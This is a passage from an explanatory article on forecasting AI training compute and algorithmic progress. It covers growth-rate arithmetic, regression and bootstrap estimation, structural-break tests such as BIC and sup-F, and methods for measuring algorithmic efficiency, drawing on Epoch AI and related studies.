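# Forecasting AI Compute and Algorithmic Progress: How Often Trends Break

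## What is being forecast, and what counts as a trend break?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often start from two quantities that have grown roughly exponentially for years: the amount of computation used to train a model, and the efficiency of the algorithms that turn this computation into performance. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until they fit a large body of data. By extending both trends, a forecaster can estimate how much more powerful models will be in 2035, or when a very large training run will become affordable. These estimates assume that the trends continue at their present pace. Technology trends sometimes break, and how much we should trust a ten-year extrapolation depends largely on how often that happens.

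### Compute, algorithms and their product

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. For any one run it is a product:

training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × length of run × utilisation

Price-performance means the computing speed, in FLOP per second, that a dollar of hardware buys. Utilisation is the share of that rated speed which the chips reach in practice. Suppose a developer owns $1 billion of chips, and each dollar bought 20 billion FLOP per second. The rated speed of the cluster is then 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, and at a utilisation of one third it comes to about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (One third is what the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed in a well-known forecast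 of 2020, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum.)

Authors measure "spending" in different ways. In the formula above, it is the price of the whole cluster. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) instead measures the cost of a single run, as chip-hours multiplied by a depreciated hardware price, plus energy. That cost already reflects the length of the run, so a forecaster who multiplied it by the length would count the length twice. The paper found that costs had risen 2.4x a year since 2016 among frontier models, which are those among the largest or most capable at their release. Its cut-off was the ten models with the most training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of estimates updated in November 2026, gives a more recent figure of 3.5x a year. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a large public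 database of AI models and produced much of the data on these trends.

Growth in compute can also be split into more chips, faster chips and longer runs. For models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips grew 1.69x a year, run length 1.53x and chip speed 1.41x. On a log scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. Epoch's split leaves out utilisation, which grew perhaps 1.1x a year, based on data for only 22 models.

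Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an equally good one took 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, efficiency rose ninefold, or 3x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute requirement for language models halved roughly every eight months, which means efficiency rose about 2.8x a year.

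Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. An early example appears in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. A developer with only 2012 methods would therefore have needed 7.5 million times the compute of that year's largest experiment to match the largest one of 2018. Forecasting models use the same product. One that Epoch AI published in 2023 multiplies investment by FLOP per dollar to get "physical FLOP", then applies an algorithmic multiplier to get "effective FLOP". The forecast date is the year in which effective FLOP passes an estimated requirement.

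The simple product is an approximation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two in a tiny model and a factor of ten in an enormous one, so no single efficiency number covers both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain appears only as compute grows, and that its size depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference. If that is right, the two trends are not independent, because a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. A forecaster who treats them as separate risks will then underestimate the combined slowdown.

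Effective compute is an input, but most people care about what models can do. One way to relate the two is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Other metrics measure capability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to combine many tests of different difficulty into one score for each model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes.

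### Straight lines and doubling times

A quantity that grows 4x a year goes from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and 256. On an ordinary graph, the early values are too close to zero to tell apart and the later ones rise steeply. A logarithmic plot gives equal height to equal factors, so the step from 1 to 4 is as tall as the step from 64 to 256, and the points lie on a straight line. The equation y = a × gᵗ becomes log y = log a + t × log g, which is a line with slope log g. In base ten, the slope is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained each year.

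Some authors state a growth rate as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. A doubling time of d months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/d), so doubling every six months is growth of 4x a year, and doubling every 20 months is about 1.5x a year.

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1.5x | 0.18 | 64-fold |
| 12 months | 2x | 0.30 | about 1,000-fold |
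| 9 months | 2.5x | 0.40 | about 10,000-fold |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | about 1 million-fold |
| 5.2 months | 5x | 0.7 | about 9 million-fold |

The rates in the table are plausible. Epoch AI currently estimates annual growth of 1.49x in the price-performance of AI chips, 2.5x in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, and 5x in the training compute of frontier language models. When growth is fast, small differences in doubling time have large effects. The doubling times in the last two rows differ by less than a month, but after ten years the results differ by a factor of about nine.

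The ECI frontier, by contrast, rises by a number of points each year (currently about 14) rather than by a factor, so a steady pace is a straight line on a linear axis.

### Jumps, changes of pace and turning points

People use "inflection point" for different events. The investor Tunguz called October 2024 a "critical inflection point" in AI, meaning an elbow after which performance climbed faster. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) meant nearly the opposite. They used the term in its mathematical sense, for the point where the second derivative changes sign, and dated it to 6 June 2025. After that date, the S-shaped curve they fitted to METR's time horizons begins to flatten, though they offer the curve as a rival hypothesis and not as a rigorous forecast. The invented series below show the difference between these meanings. All start at 100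 and roughly double each year at first.

| Year | Unbroken trend | Jump | Change of pace | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 188 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 337 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 557 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 826 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 25,600 | 1,089 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 12,800 | 102,400 | 1,296 |

A jump is a sudden rise in level. In year 3 the value is 1,600, twice what the trend implied, and afterwards it goes back to doubling every year. On a logarithmic plot, the line shifts upward and continues parallel to its old course. The trend would have reached 1,600 in year 4, so this is a jump of one year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for what it implies about AI, measures jumps this way in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) and calls them discontinuities. In its example, a quantity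 stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

The group records only jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. That threshold is sensible for bridge spans or ship sizes, but it is very hard to meet in a fast-growing series. At 4.5x a year, ten years of progress at once would be a rise of more than three million-fold. A hundredfold overnight increase in training compute would not qualify, because it equals only about three years of growth at that rate. Finding no large jumps in such a series is therefore weak evidence that it moves smoothly.

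In a change of pace, the growth rate shifts and stays at its new level. In the table, the yearly growth factor rises from two to four after year 2, which appears as a kink in the line on a logarithmic plot. The printing press sped up growth in the number of books produced in Western Europe. AI Impacts found that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. A jump and a change of pace can also happen together. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest known temperature of superconduction by the equivalent of 140 years' progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

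In year 3 the jump and the change of pace both stand at 1,600, so nobody looking at the data that year could tell which had happened. By year 6 they differ by a factor of eight. Under the working rule in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, one surprising point does not alter the expected rate, but two in a row generally start a new trend. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, one of its candidate fits allowed the level and the slope to shift separately.

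The last column is an S-curve, specifically a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,600. Its yearly gains grow from 88 to 269 and then shrink. The turning point, where growth per year is greatest, lies at half the ceiling, just before year 4. A logarithmic plot shows no distinct change at that point because the line bends from the start, with the yearly factor falling from 1.88 in the first year to 1.48 in the fourth and 1.19 in the sixth. A trend break is a lasting departure from a fitted trend, whether a jump or a change of pace, so whether this curve contains one depends on what the forecaster fitted. A forecaster who fitted an exponential sees a shortfall that widens every year, but one who fitted the right S-curve sees no departure. Cotra's 2020 forecast treated hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress all as logistic curves, so an eventual slowdown was part of the trend.

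A trend break must also be lasting. According to Epoch AI, the price-performance of AI chips was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That looks like a jump over a few quarters, but it is one step in a trend that has averaged 1.49x a year since 2023.

### One event, several series

Suppose hardware spending doubles each year, price-performance grows 1.5x a year and run length stays the same, so training compute grows 3x a year. If investors then become keener and spending starts to grow 4x a year, training compute grows 6x. The trends in training compute and effective compute both break, even though price-performance still grows 1.5x. Components can also break without changing the trend in training compute. If price-performance growth slows from 1.5x to 1.2x while spending growth rises from 2x to 2.5x, training compute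 still grows 3x.

A trend can break on one measure but not on another. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet they brought no clear progress in energy per dollar, though the cost data are poor. In AI, the growth of new chip capacity fell from roughly 6x a year in 2023 to about 2.5x a year afterwards, but Epoch AI still describes the training compute of frontier language models by a single rate of 5x a year since 2020. This may be partly because one line fitted to six years of data would average over a recent slowdown. But the two series also measure different things, and training compute can grow faster than chip capacity if developers give a larger share of the world's chips to their biggest training run.

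Run length may be the next case. A run that goes on too long loses out to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months, and that frontier models would reach this limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). If run length stopped growing, the product in the physical split above would drop from about 3.6x a year to 2.4x, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

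A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a stated class of comparable cases over a stated time. It applies only to the kind of series it was measured on. A count of breaks in chip price trends can't be used for training compute, because training compute trends can also break when budget trends do.

### What one break does to a ten-year forecast

If training compute grows 4.5x a year, close to the 4.4x that Epoch AI gives for the period since 2010, it rises 3.4 million-fold in ten years, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. If growth instead slows to 1.5x a year after the first five years, the total rise is about 14,000-fold, or 4.15 orders of magnitude. Growth would slow to roughly that rate if budgets and run lengths stopped growing and only price-performance kept improving. The two forecasts are identical for the first five years but differ by a factor of 243 after ten.

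The gap is more striking when measured in dates. A milestone that needs 6.5 orders of magnitude arrives in year 10 on the unbroken trend and between years 23 and 24 on the broken one. Jumps matter much less over such a span. A sudden tenfold rise in compute, followed by growth at the old pace, would bring the same milestone forward by only a year and a half.

A long forecast depends heavily on the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a trend which has held so far breaks. If a trend has a 2% chance of breaking in any given year, it has an 82% chance of lasting a decade. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance of lasting a decade falls to 35%.

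## How is a growth rate estimated, and how is a change of pace told from noise?

Counting how often a trend breaks requires estimating the trend first. The usual method is log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the values. The example below uses five invented models, one for each year.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithm (base ten) | Fitted line | Residual |
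|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 20.0 | 20.14 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 8.0 × 10²⁰ | 20.9 | 20.72 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 21.2 | 21.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²² | 22.1 | 21.88 | +0.22 |
| 4 | 2.0 × 10²² | 22.3 | 22.46 | −0.16 |

The line passes through the average point, which is year 2 and a logarithm of 21.3. Its slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t is the year, y is the logarithm and the bars mark averages. For the top half, multiply each model's distance from the average year by its distance from the average logarithm, then add up the five products to get 5.8. The squared distances in years add up to 10. The slope is therefore 0.58 orders of magnitude a year, and since 10^0.58 is 3.8, compute grew 3.8x a year. The residuals are the vertical gaps between the points and the line, and no other straight line makes the sum of their squares smaller.

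Comparing only year 0 with year 3 would give 5.1x a year, because the year 3 model happens to lie well above the line. Regression uses all five points, so that one model has less effect on the estimate. The regression is fitted to logarithms because errors in compute estimates are usually multiplicative (an estimate may be off by a factor of two, say), and because on the raw scale the newest models are so much larger than the old ones that they would determine the fit almost alone.

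The slope's standard error, which measures its uncertainty, is s ÷ √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², where s is the typical size of a residual, about 0.21 here. That gives a standard error of 0.067 and a 90% interval of 2.6x to 5.5x a year, which is wide, as expected with only five points. If the series ran for twice as many years with the same number of models per year, the sum under the root would grow about eightfold, so a longer series gives a much more precise estimate of the growth rate.

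In real data, too, growth estimates are less certain over shorter periods. In a 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For the last 27 months of that period, it estimated 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The second interval is nearly ten times as wide on a log scale and is consistent with either a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

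### Which models, and from when

The 4.1x figure is for "notable" models. Epoch AI counted a model as notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it was historically important, or many people used it. Its database held 333 compute estimates for such models since 2010, up from 98 in its previous analysis in 2022. For frontier models, which the study defined as those in the top 10 by training compute when they came out, growth was 5.3x a year (4.9x to 5.7x).

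Notable models vary widely in training compute. In the spring of 2022 they ranged from DITTO, a language model with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, to Google's PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴, according to Epoch AI's database. The running top 10 excludes small models because a new model enters only if it used more compute than the tenth-largest so far, so its points lie much closer to the trend line.

The estimated growth rate depends much more on the type of selection rule than on the choice of ten as the cut-off. With any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, the slope stays between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. In 2022 Epoch AI used a different rule, which defined large-scale models as those at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of a two-year window. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives 3.7x a year, with an interval of 3.4x to 4.0x. This interval doesn't overlap the one for the running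 top 10, although both rules aim to pick out the largest models of their time. Over ten years, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of 36.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the dates chosen. Using only models from before June 2020, the study found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the top 10. Adding four more years of data raised the rate for notable models to 4.1x and lowered the rate for the top 10 to 5.3x. The starting year of 2010 matters too, because compute grew much more slowly before then, in the first of the three eras that a later section describes.

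Language models illustrate how the choice of start date can make a growth rate misleading. Measured from June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer design that most language models now use, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year. These models began far below the largest systems in other fields and caught up around 2020. Among the top 10 language models, growth after mid-2020 was 5.0x a year. A forecaster who extended the 9.5x rate would have assumed that catch-up growth would continue indefinitely. For OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, the estimate was 10.9x a year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x, which is too wide to be of much use.

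### Two models that bend the trend

Points far from the line strongly affect a least-squares fit, because a point twice as far away counts four times as much. In the 2024 study, the problematic points were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind systems that play the board game Go. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, and Epoch AI considered them poor examples of modern machine learning.

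Dropping the two AlphaGo models barely changes the slope of a single straight line, which stays at 5.3x a year. Both appeared in October 2017, near the middle of the period, so they raise the line without tilting it much. They have a much larger effect on a line that may bend, because high points close to the bend pull it upwards, making growth look faster before the bend and slower after it. Growth after the bend is 3.3x a year with the AlphaGo models and 4.2x without them, which compounds to a roughly tenfold difference after ten years.

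These outliers may also have been partly measurement error. Epoch AI has apparently lowered its estimates since then. A later version of its table lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰. Both are at most a tenth of the figure for GNMT, a translation system from 2016, so neither would now stand out. Training compute is rarely public, so analysts often have to infer it from the hardware, the length of the run or the size of the model.

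### What a bootstrap interval covers

The study's intervals come from a method called the bootstrap. Suppose the sample has 333 models. The computer draws 333 models from it at random, putting each back after the draw, so some appear twice or more and others not at all. It fits a line to this new sample, notes the slope and starts again. Epoch AI did this 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the slopes form a 90% interval. (The study labels some of the same intervals 80% in one place and 90% in another, so their edges shouldn't be taken too literally.)

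The method needs no formula for the shape of the noise. It can also put an interval around a break date, or count how often a statistical model with a break outperforms one without. But it treats every AI model as an independent draw. Several models may come from the same company and cluster, and the whole industry may invest heavily in one year and less in the next. In that case, 333 models carry less information than 333 independent ones would, and the interval is too narrow. The interval also doesn't account for choices made before the draw, such as how to define a large model, so two definitions can yield intervals that don't overlap.

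### Fitting a line that may break

To look for a change of pace, an analyst compares the straight line with a kinked one. If C is training compute and τ (tau) is the date of the break, the kinked exponential is

log C = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Before τ, the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ, the slope is b + c, and the two segments meet at τ. The discontinuous exponential adds a constant d after τ, so the level can jump when the slope changes. Epoch AI also tried hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

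The date τ is unknown, so the analyst fits a trend to each side of every candidate date by least squares and keeps the date with the best overall fit. The study required at least ten models on each side. Without such a minimum, the best fit could include a "trend" based on only two or three points at the edge of the data.

A kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it becomes straight when c is zero. A closer fit is therefore no evidence of a break unless the improvement exceeds what the extra freedom would bring by chance. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) sets a price on that freedom:

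BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities to estimate, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the best version of the model. A lower BIC is better. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the BIC equals n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. A kink adds two quantities, c and τ, so with 100 data points it lowers the BIC only if it cuts the RSS by at least 9%. A discontinuity adds three quantities and must cut the RSS by at least 13%.

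Cross-validation tests the line on data left out of the fit. In the tenfold version, the computer splits the models into ten groups, fits the line to nine of them, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until it has predicted every group. The score is the average squared error of the predictions, and again lower is better. The 2024 study used both methods.

| Sample | Trend | BIC | Cross-validation error | Yearly growth (after any break) | Break date |
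|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Straight | 1,352 | 3.27 | 4.1x | none |
| | Kinked | 1,358 | 3.27 | 5.6x | December 2018 |
| | Discontinuous | 1,361 | 3.28 | 4.6x | December 2018 |
| Top 10 | Straight | 239 | 0.74 | 5.3x | none |
| | Kinked | 201 | 0.63 | 3.3x | January 2018 |
| | Discontinuous | 195 | 0.60 | 4.4x | June 2018 |
| Top 10 without the two AlphaGo models | Straight | 222 | 0.53 | 5.3x | none |
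| | Kinked | 202 | 0.51 | 4.2x | January 2018 |
| | Discontinuous | 203 | 0.54 | 4.8x | August 2018 |

For notable models, the straight line has the lowest BIC, and the cross-validation errors are nearly equal. Yet the kinked line ranked first in 42% of the bootstrap samples and the discontinuous line in 46%. Those shares probably overstate the evidence for a break, because a bootstrap sample contains some models several times, and repeated points favor a more flexible curve. Epoch AI concluded that no alternative was robustly better than simple exponential growth, but that it could not rule out an acceleration.

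For the top 10, both kinds of break beat the straight line in every bootstrap sample, with or without the AlphaGo models. Epoch AI summarised this as a slowdown to 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x) around 2018, with the date uncertain between October 2016 and August 2019. Lohn's 2023 analysis of Epoch AI's data, which used a different rule for which models counted, also found a slowdown after about 2017.

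This evidence is very strong by the BIC but much weaker by cross-validation, at least once the AlphaGo models are removed. The kink then lowers the cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuity raises it slightly. Epoch AI was more cautious about a similar conflict in the data on Google DeepMind's largest models. It kept the straight line there, although a discontinuity cut the BIC from 186 to 153, because the cross-validation error rose from 1.37 to 1.50. Cross-validation with random groups is also a mild test of a forecasting tool. Most of the held-out models have neighbours on both sides in time, which makes them easier to predict than the newest models would be from older ones.

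Growth may instead have slowed gradually. None of the four candidate trends was a smooth slowdown, so a kink may have been the closest available shape. A gradual slowdown would fit the date range of almost three years, and it also fits Epoch AI's explanation, though Epoch said it was not confident in it. Epoch suggested that developers could scale up quickly before 2018 because their experiments were small compared with the hardware they could get. Its explanation for the slowdown was that experiments beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

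As a final check, the study extended the trend from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. At 4x to 5x a year, the largest model of March 2023 should have used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. But the growth rate had been estimated partly from the same data used in this test. Using only the rates visible in mid-2020, 3.2x and 6.9x a year, the range would have been roughly 0.8 to 7 × 10²⁵, which still contains the GPT-4 estimate but is much wider.

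All these figures are now out of date. Epoch AI's latest estimate is the 5x a year already given for frontier language models, which is based on the top five models since 2020. A summary on Epoch AI's website gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The comparable 2024 estimate was 5.0x for top language models after mid-2020, so the central estimate has barely changed. The old 4.2x covered AI models of every kind since 2018, so the difference between it and the new 5x is not evidence of an acceleration.

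The same summary puts the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, after the 2024 study, so it is a fairer test of the trend. Extending the line from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year gives 4 × 10²⁶ to 11 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that date. Grok 4 is near the lower end of that range, so the trend held.

### Why a searched-for break needs a stricter test

Many analysts would check a suspected break with an F-test, which compares the fit with and without it:

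F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁) ÷ q] ÷ [RSS₁ ÷ (n − k)]

RSS₀ and RSS₁ are the sums of squared residuals for the unbroken and broken lines, q is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, and k is the total number of coefficients. If the analyst chose the break date in advance, for instance because a new chip went on sale that month, F has a known distribution when there is no break. In that case, when only one coefficient may change and the sample is large, F exceeds about 3.8 only 5% of the time.

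That threshold is wrong for an analyst who tries every date and reports the best one, because each date is another chance for noise to look like a break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains that the standard theory fails here because the break date τ has no true value if there is no break. The sup-F test accounts for the search. The analyst computes F for every candidate date, takes the largest value (the supremum), and compares it with the largest values that series without breaks would produce.

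Andrews (2003), in a short correction to that paper, published thresholds based on 100,000 simulations. These are the ones for a single coefficient.

| Dates searched | Exceeded by chance 10% of the time | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the midpoint | 2.69 | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle 30% of the sample | 5.49 | 6.97 | 10.40 |
| Middle 70% | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 90% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

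Searching the middle 70% of a series for a break more than doubles the threshold for significance at the 5% level. By the same theory, someone who searched that range but kept the threshold of 3.79 would find a "break" in more than a third of series that have none.

The correction makes some results of the 2024 study less convincing. Besides the BIC, Epoch AI reported ordinary chi-squared tests, which in large samples work like the F-test. For notable models, the p-value was 0.011 for the kink and 0.008 for the discontinuity. Many readers would call both significant, but for one coefficient, a p-value of 0.011 corresponds to a statistic of about 6.5, below even the 10% threshold for a search of the middle 70%. By contrast, the slowdown in the top 10 had a p-value of about 0.00000015 without the AlphaGo models, which corresponds to a statistic of roughly 28, far above any threshold in the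 table.

Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure finds the best dates by least squares, then tests each segment for one more break until no further break passes. They also explain why the search must exclude the ends of the sample. As the search moves closer to the ends, the largest F statistic grows without bound even when there is no break, so the threshold has to rise and real breaks become harder to detect.

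Neither set of thresholds fits AI trends exactly. Bai and Perron excluded explanatory variables that trend over time, and in a growth regression the explanatory variable is time. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or when the size of the noise varies. They suggested a "wild bootstrap", in which the computer builds an artificial series by multiplying each residual by a random number (such as plus or minus one) and adding the results to the unbroken line. It then runs the whole search on this series and records the largest F. After many repetitions, the threshold is set at the value that only 5% of the recorded Fs exceed. Every artificial series has the same dates and the same uneven scatter as the real one, so the threshold suits the data.

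A high sup-F also doesn't prove that a sudden break happened. A slow bend can produce one as well.

### Recent breaks are the hardest to see

Forecasters care most about recent breaks, which the tests are worst at finding. If the data are spread evenly over 16 years and the search leaves out the last 15%, it can't find a break in the last 2.4 years.

Relaxing that rule doesn't help much. Right after a change of pace, the old and new trends are almost at the same level, and the gap between them grows only with time. If the old trend is known well, developers release r models a year and the residuals have a typical size s, then the standard error of the change in slope after m years is about s ÷ √(r·m³/3). Information about the change grows with the cube of the time since it happened, so the first few months contribute almost nothing.

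Suppose compute growth halves from 5x to 2.5x a year, a drop of 0.30 orders of magnitude, with ten models a year and a typical residual of 0.4. After six months, the standard error of the estimated change is 0.62, twice the size of the change. It falls to 0.22 after a year and 0.08 after two. A sup-F test at the 5% level requires a change of 2.9 standard errors (√8.68), which the break would have an even chance of reaching only after some 20 months. Until then, an observer can correctly report "no significant change" even though a forecast based on the old rate may already be badly wrong.

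The 2024 study shows that growth estimates can become very imprecise when the search for a break runs close to the end of the data. Its kinked fit for notable models put recent growth at 5.6x a year, but the interval reached up to 107,494x, presumably because the break landed near the end in some bootstrap samples, leaving only a few points to estimate the final growth rate. For notable language models, the best discontinuous fit had a break in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, followed by growth of 71x a year, with an interval from 3.9x to 9,773x. Epoch AI set this fit aside because its BIC was higher than the straight line's. Without that comparison, someone could have cited the fit as evidence of a surge in compute after the release.

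### The choice of metric, and how soon an alarm could ring

Analysts can choose the metric as well as the sample, looking for breaks in training compute, cost, chip sales, benchmark scores or time horizons. If five of these series were independent and had no breaks, testing each at the 5% level would still produce at least one false break 23% of the time. Analysts can guard against this by choosing the metric, sample and threshold before looking at the data, or at least by reporting every version, as the 2024 study largely did.

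An acceleration is especially hard to identify from a single benchmark, because scores typically follow an S-curve between zero and 100%, and steady progress looks like a sudden acceleration on the steep part of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of this problem by estimating the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model. The paper also simulates how soon this method could detect an acceleration.

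In the simulation, model capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast. A typical run contains 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks that become steadily harder. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the analysis keeps only scores between 5% and 95%. The detection program estimates the models' capabilities from these scores alone. It then fits a kinked line to the frontier models, with the break date left open, and reports an acceleration if the slope after the kink exceeds the slope before it by more than a set ratio.

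With a moderate amount of noise, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the program detected a fourfold or eightfold speed-up hardly any sooner than a doubling.

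Two to three months is much shorter than the 20 months in the invented case above. This is partly because the simulation has 60 models a year, but mainly because the program reports an acceleration whenever the ratio of slopes is large, without checking whether noise alone could have produced that ratio. This rule often raises false alarms. In simulated worlds without any acceleration, the program still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

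If there is a 10% chance that a real acceleration begins during the period watched, and the program detects every one, then 1,000 such periods would produce 100 correct alarms and 342 false ones (38% of 900). Fewer than one alarm in four would be real. At the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, 44% of alarms would be real. At the 38% rate, watching three independent metrics would produce at least one false alarm about three times in four when nothing had changed.

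*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* recommends the method as a monitoring tool that flags possible accelerations for closer study. The paper calls its detection rule ad hoc and suggests that sequential testing, a branch of statistics for analyzing data repeatedly as they arrive, could make it more reliable. On real benchmark data, the method found a 1.95-fold acceleration beginning in April 2024, just under the paper's twofold threshold for an alarm.

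## How is the rate of algorithmic progress measured?

Analysts measure algorithmic progress by comparing the training compute of models that perform equally well. Such models are hard to find because developers rarely build a new model just to match an old one, and two models that tie on one test may differ on another. Analysts have approached this problem in three ways, and their estimates of the yearly gain now range from about 3x to 60x.

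### Matching an old result

The most direct method is to pick an old result, train newer designs until they reach it, and count the compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. It had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. For each later design, they calculated

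training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed to reach 79.1%

EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7x a year.

Other tasks gave very different rates, so even in 2020 there was no single rate of algorithmic progress. In translation from English to French, the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier, which is almost 4x a year. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go a year later with an eighth of the compute.

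This method needs no assumption about how performance depends on compute. But it requires retraining the models, and few outsiders could afford to retrain a frontier language model just to measure efficiency. It also measures progress towards a target that the field passed long ago. Researchers now mostly infer efficiency from models that developers have already trained for other purposes.

### Adding time to a scaling law

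Anson Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results on standard text datasets, for models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted one formula to all of them:

L = E + A ÷ (N·e^(g₁t))^α + B ÷ (D·e^(g₂t))^β

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and t is the number of years since a reference date. E is the error that no model could remove. A, B, α and β describe how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as models and datasets grow. Without the two terms in t, this would be an ordinary scaling law.

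Under the time terms, a developer can reach the same loss after t years with a model smaller by a factor of e^(g₁t) and a dataset smaller by a factor of e^(g₂t). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the compute required falls by a factor of e^((g₁+g₂)t), halving every ln 2 ÷ (g₁ + g₂) years. If g₁ and g₂ were both 0.52, for instance, it would halve every eight months.

The paper's central estimate was also eight months, or 2.8x a year. Its 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3x down to 1.8x a year. The interval is wide partly because newer models also tended to use more compute. The formula can separate the effect of better algorithms on loss from the effect of larger models because people kept publishing small models in later years.

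The formula cannot show trend breaks because it assumes that g₁ and g₂ are constant. It returns one average rate for the whole period, even if progress came in bursts. Its data end in 2023 and cover only text prediction. Much of the later progress came from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, such as rewarding it for correct answers to math problems.

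### Reading compute off a capability scale

Benchmark scores do reflect post-training. The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many of them with this formula:

score = σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

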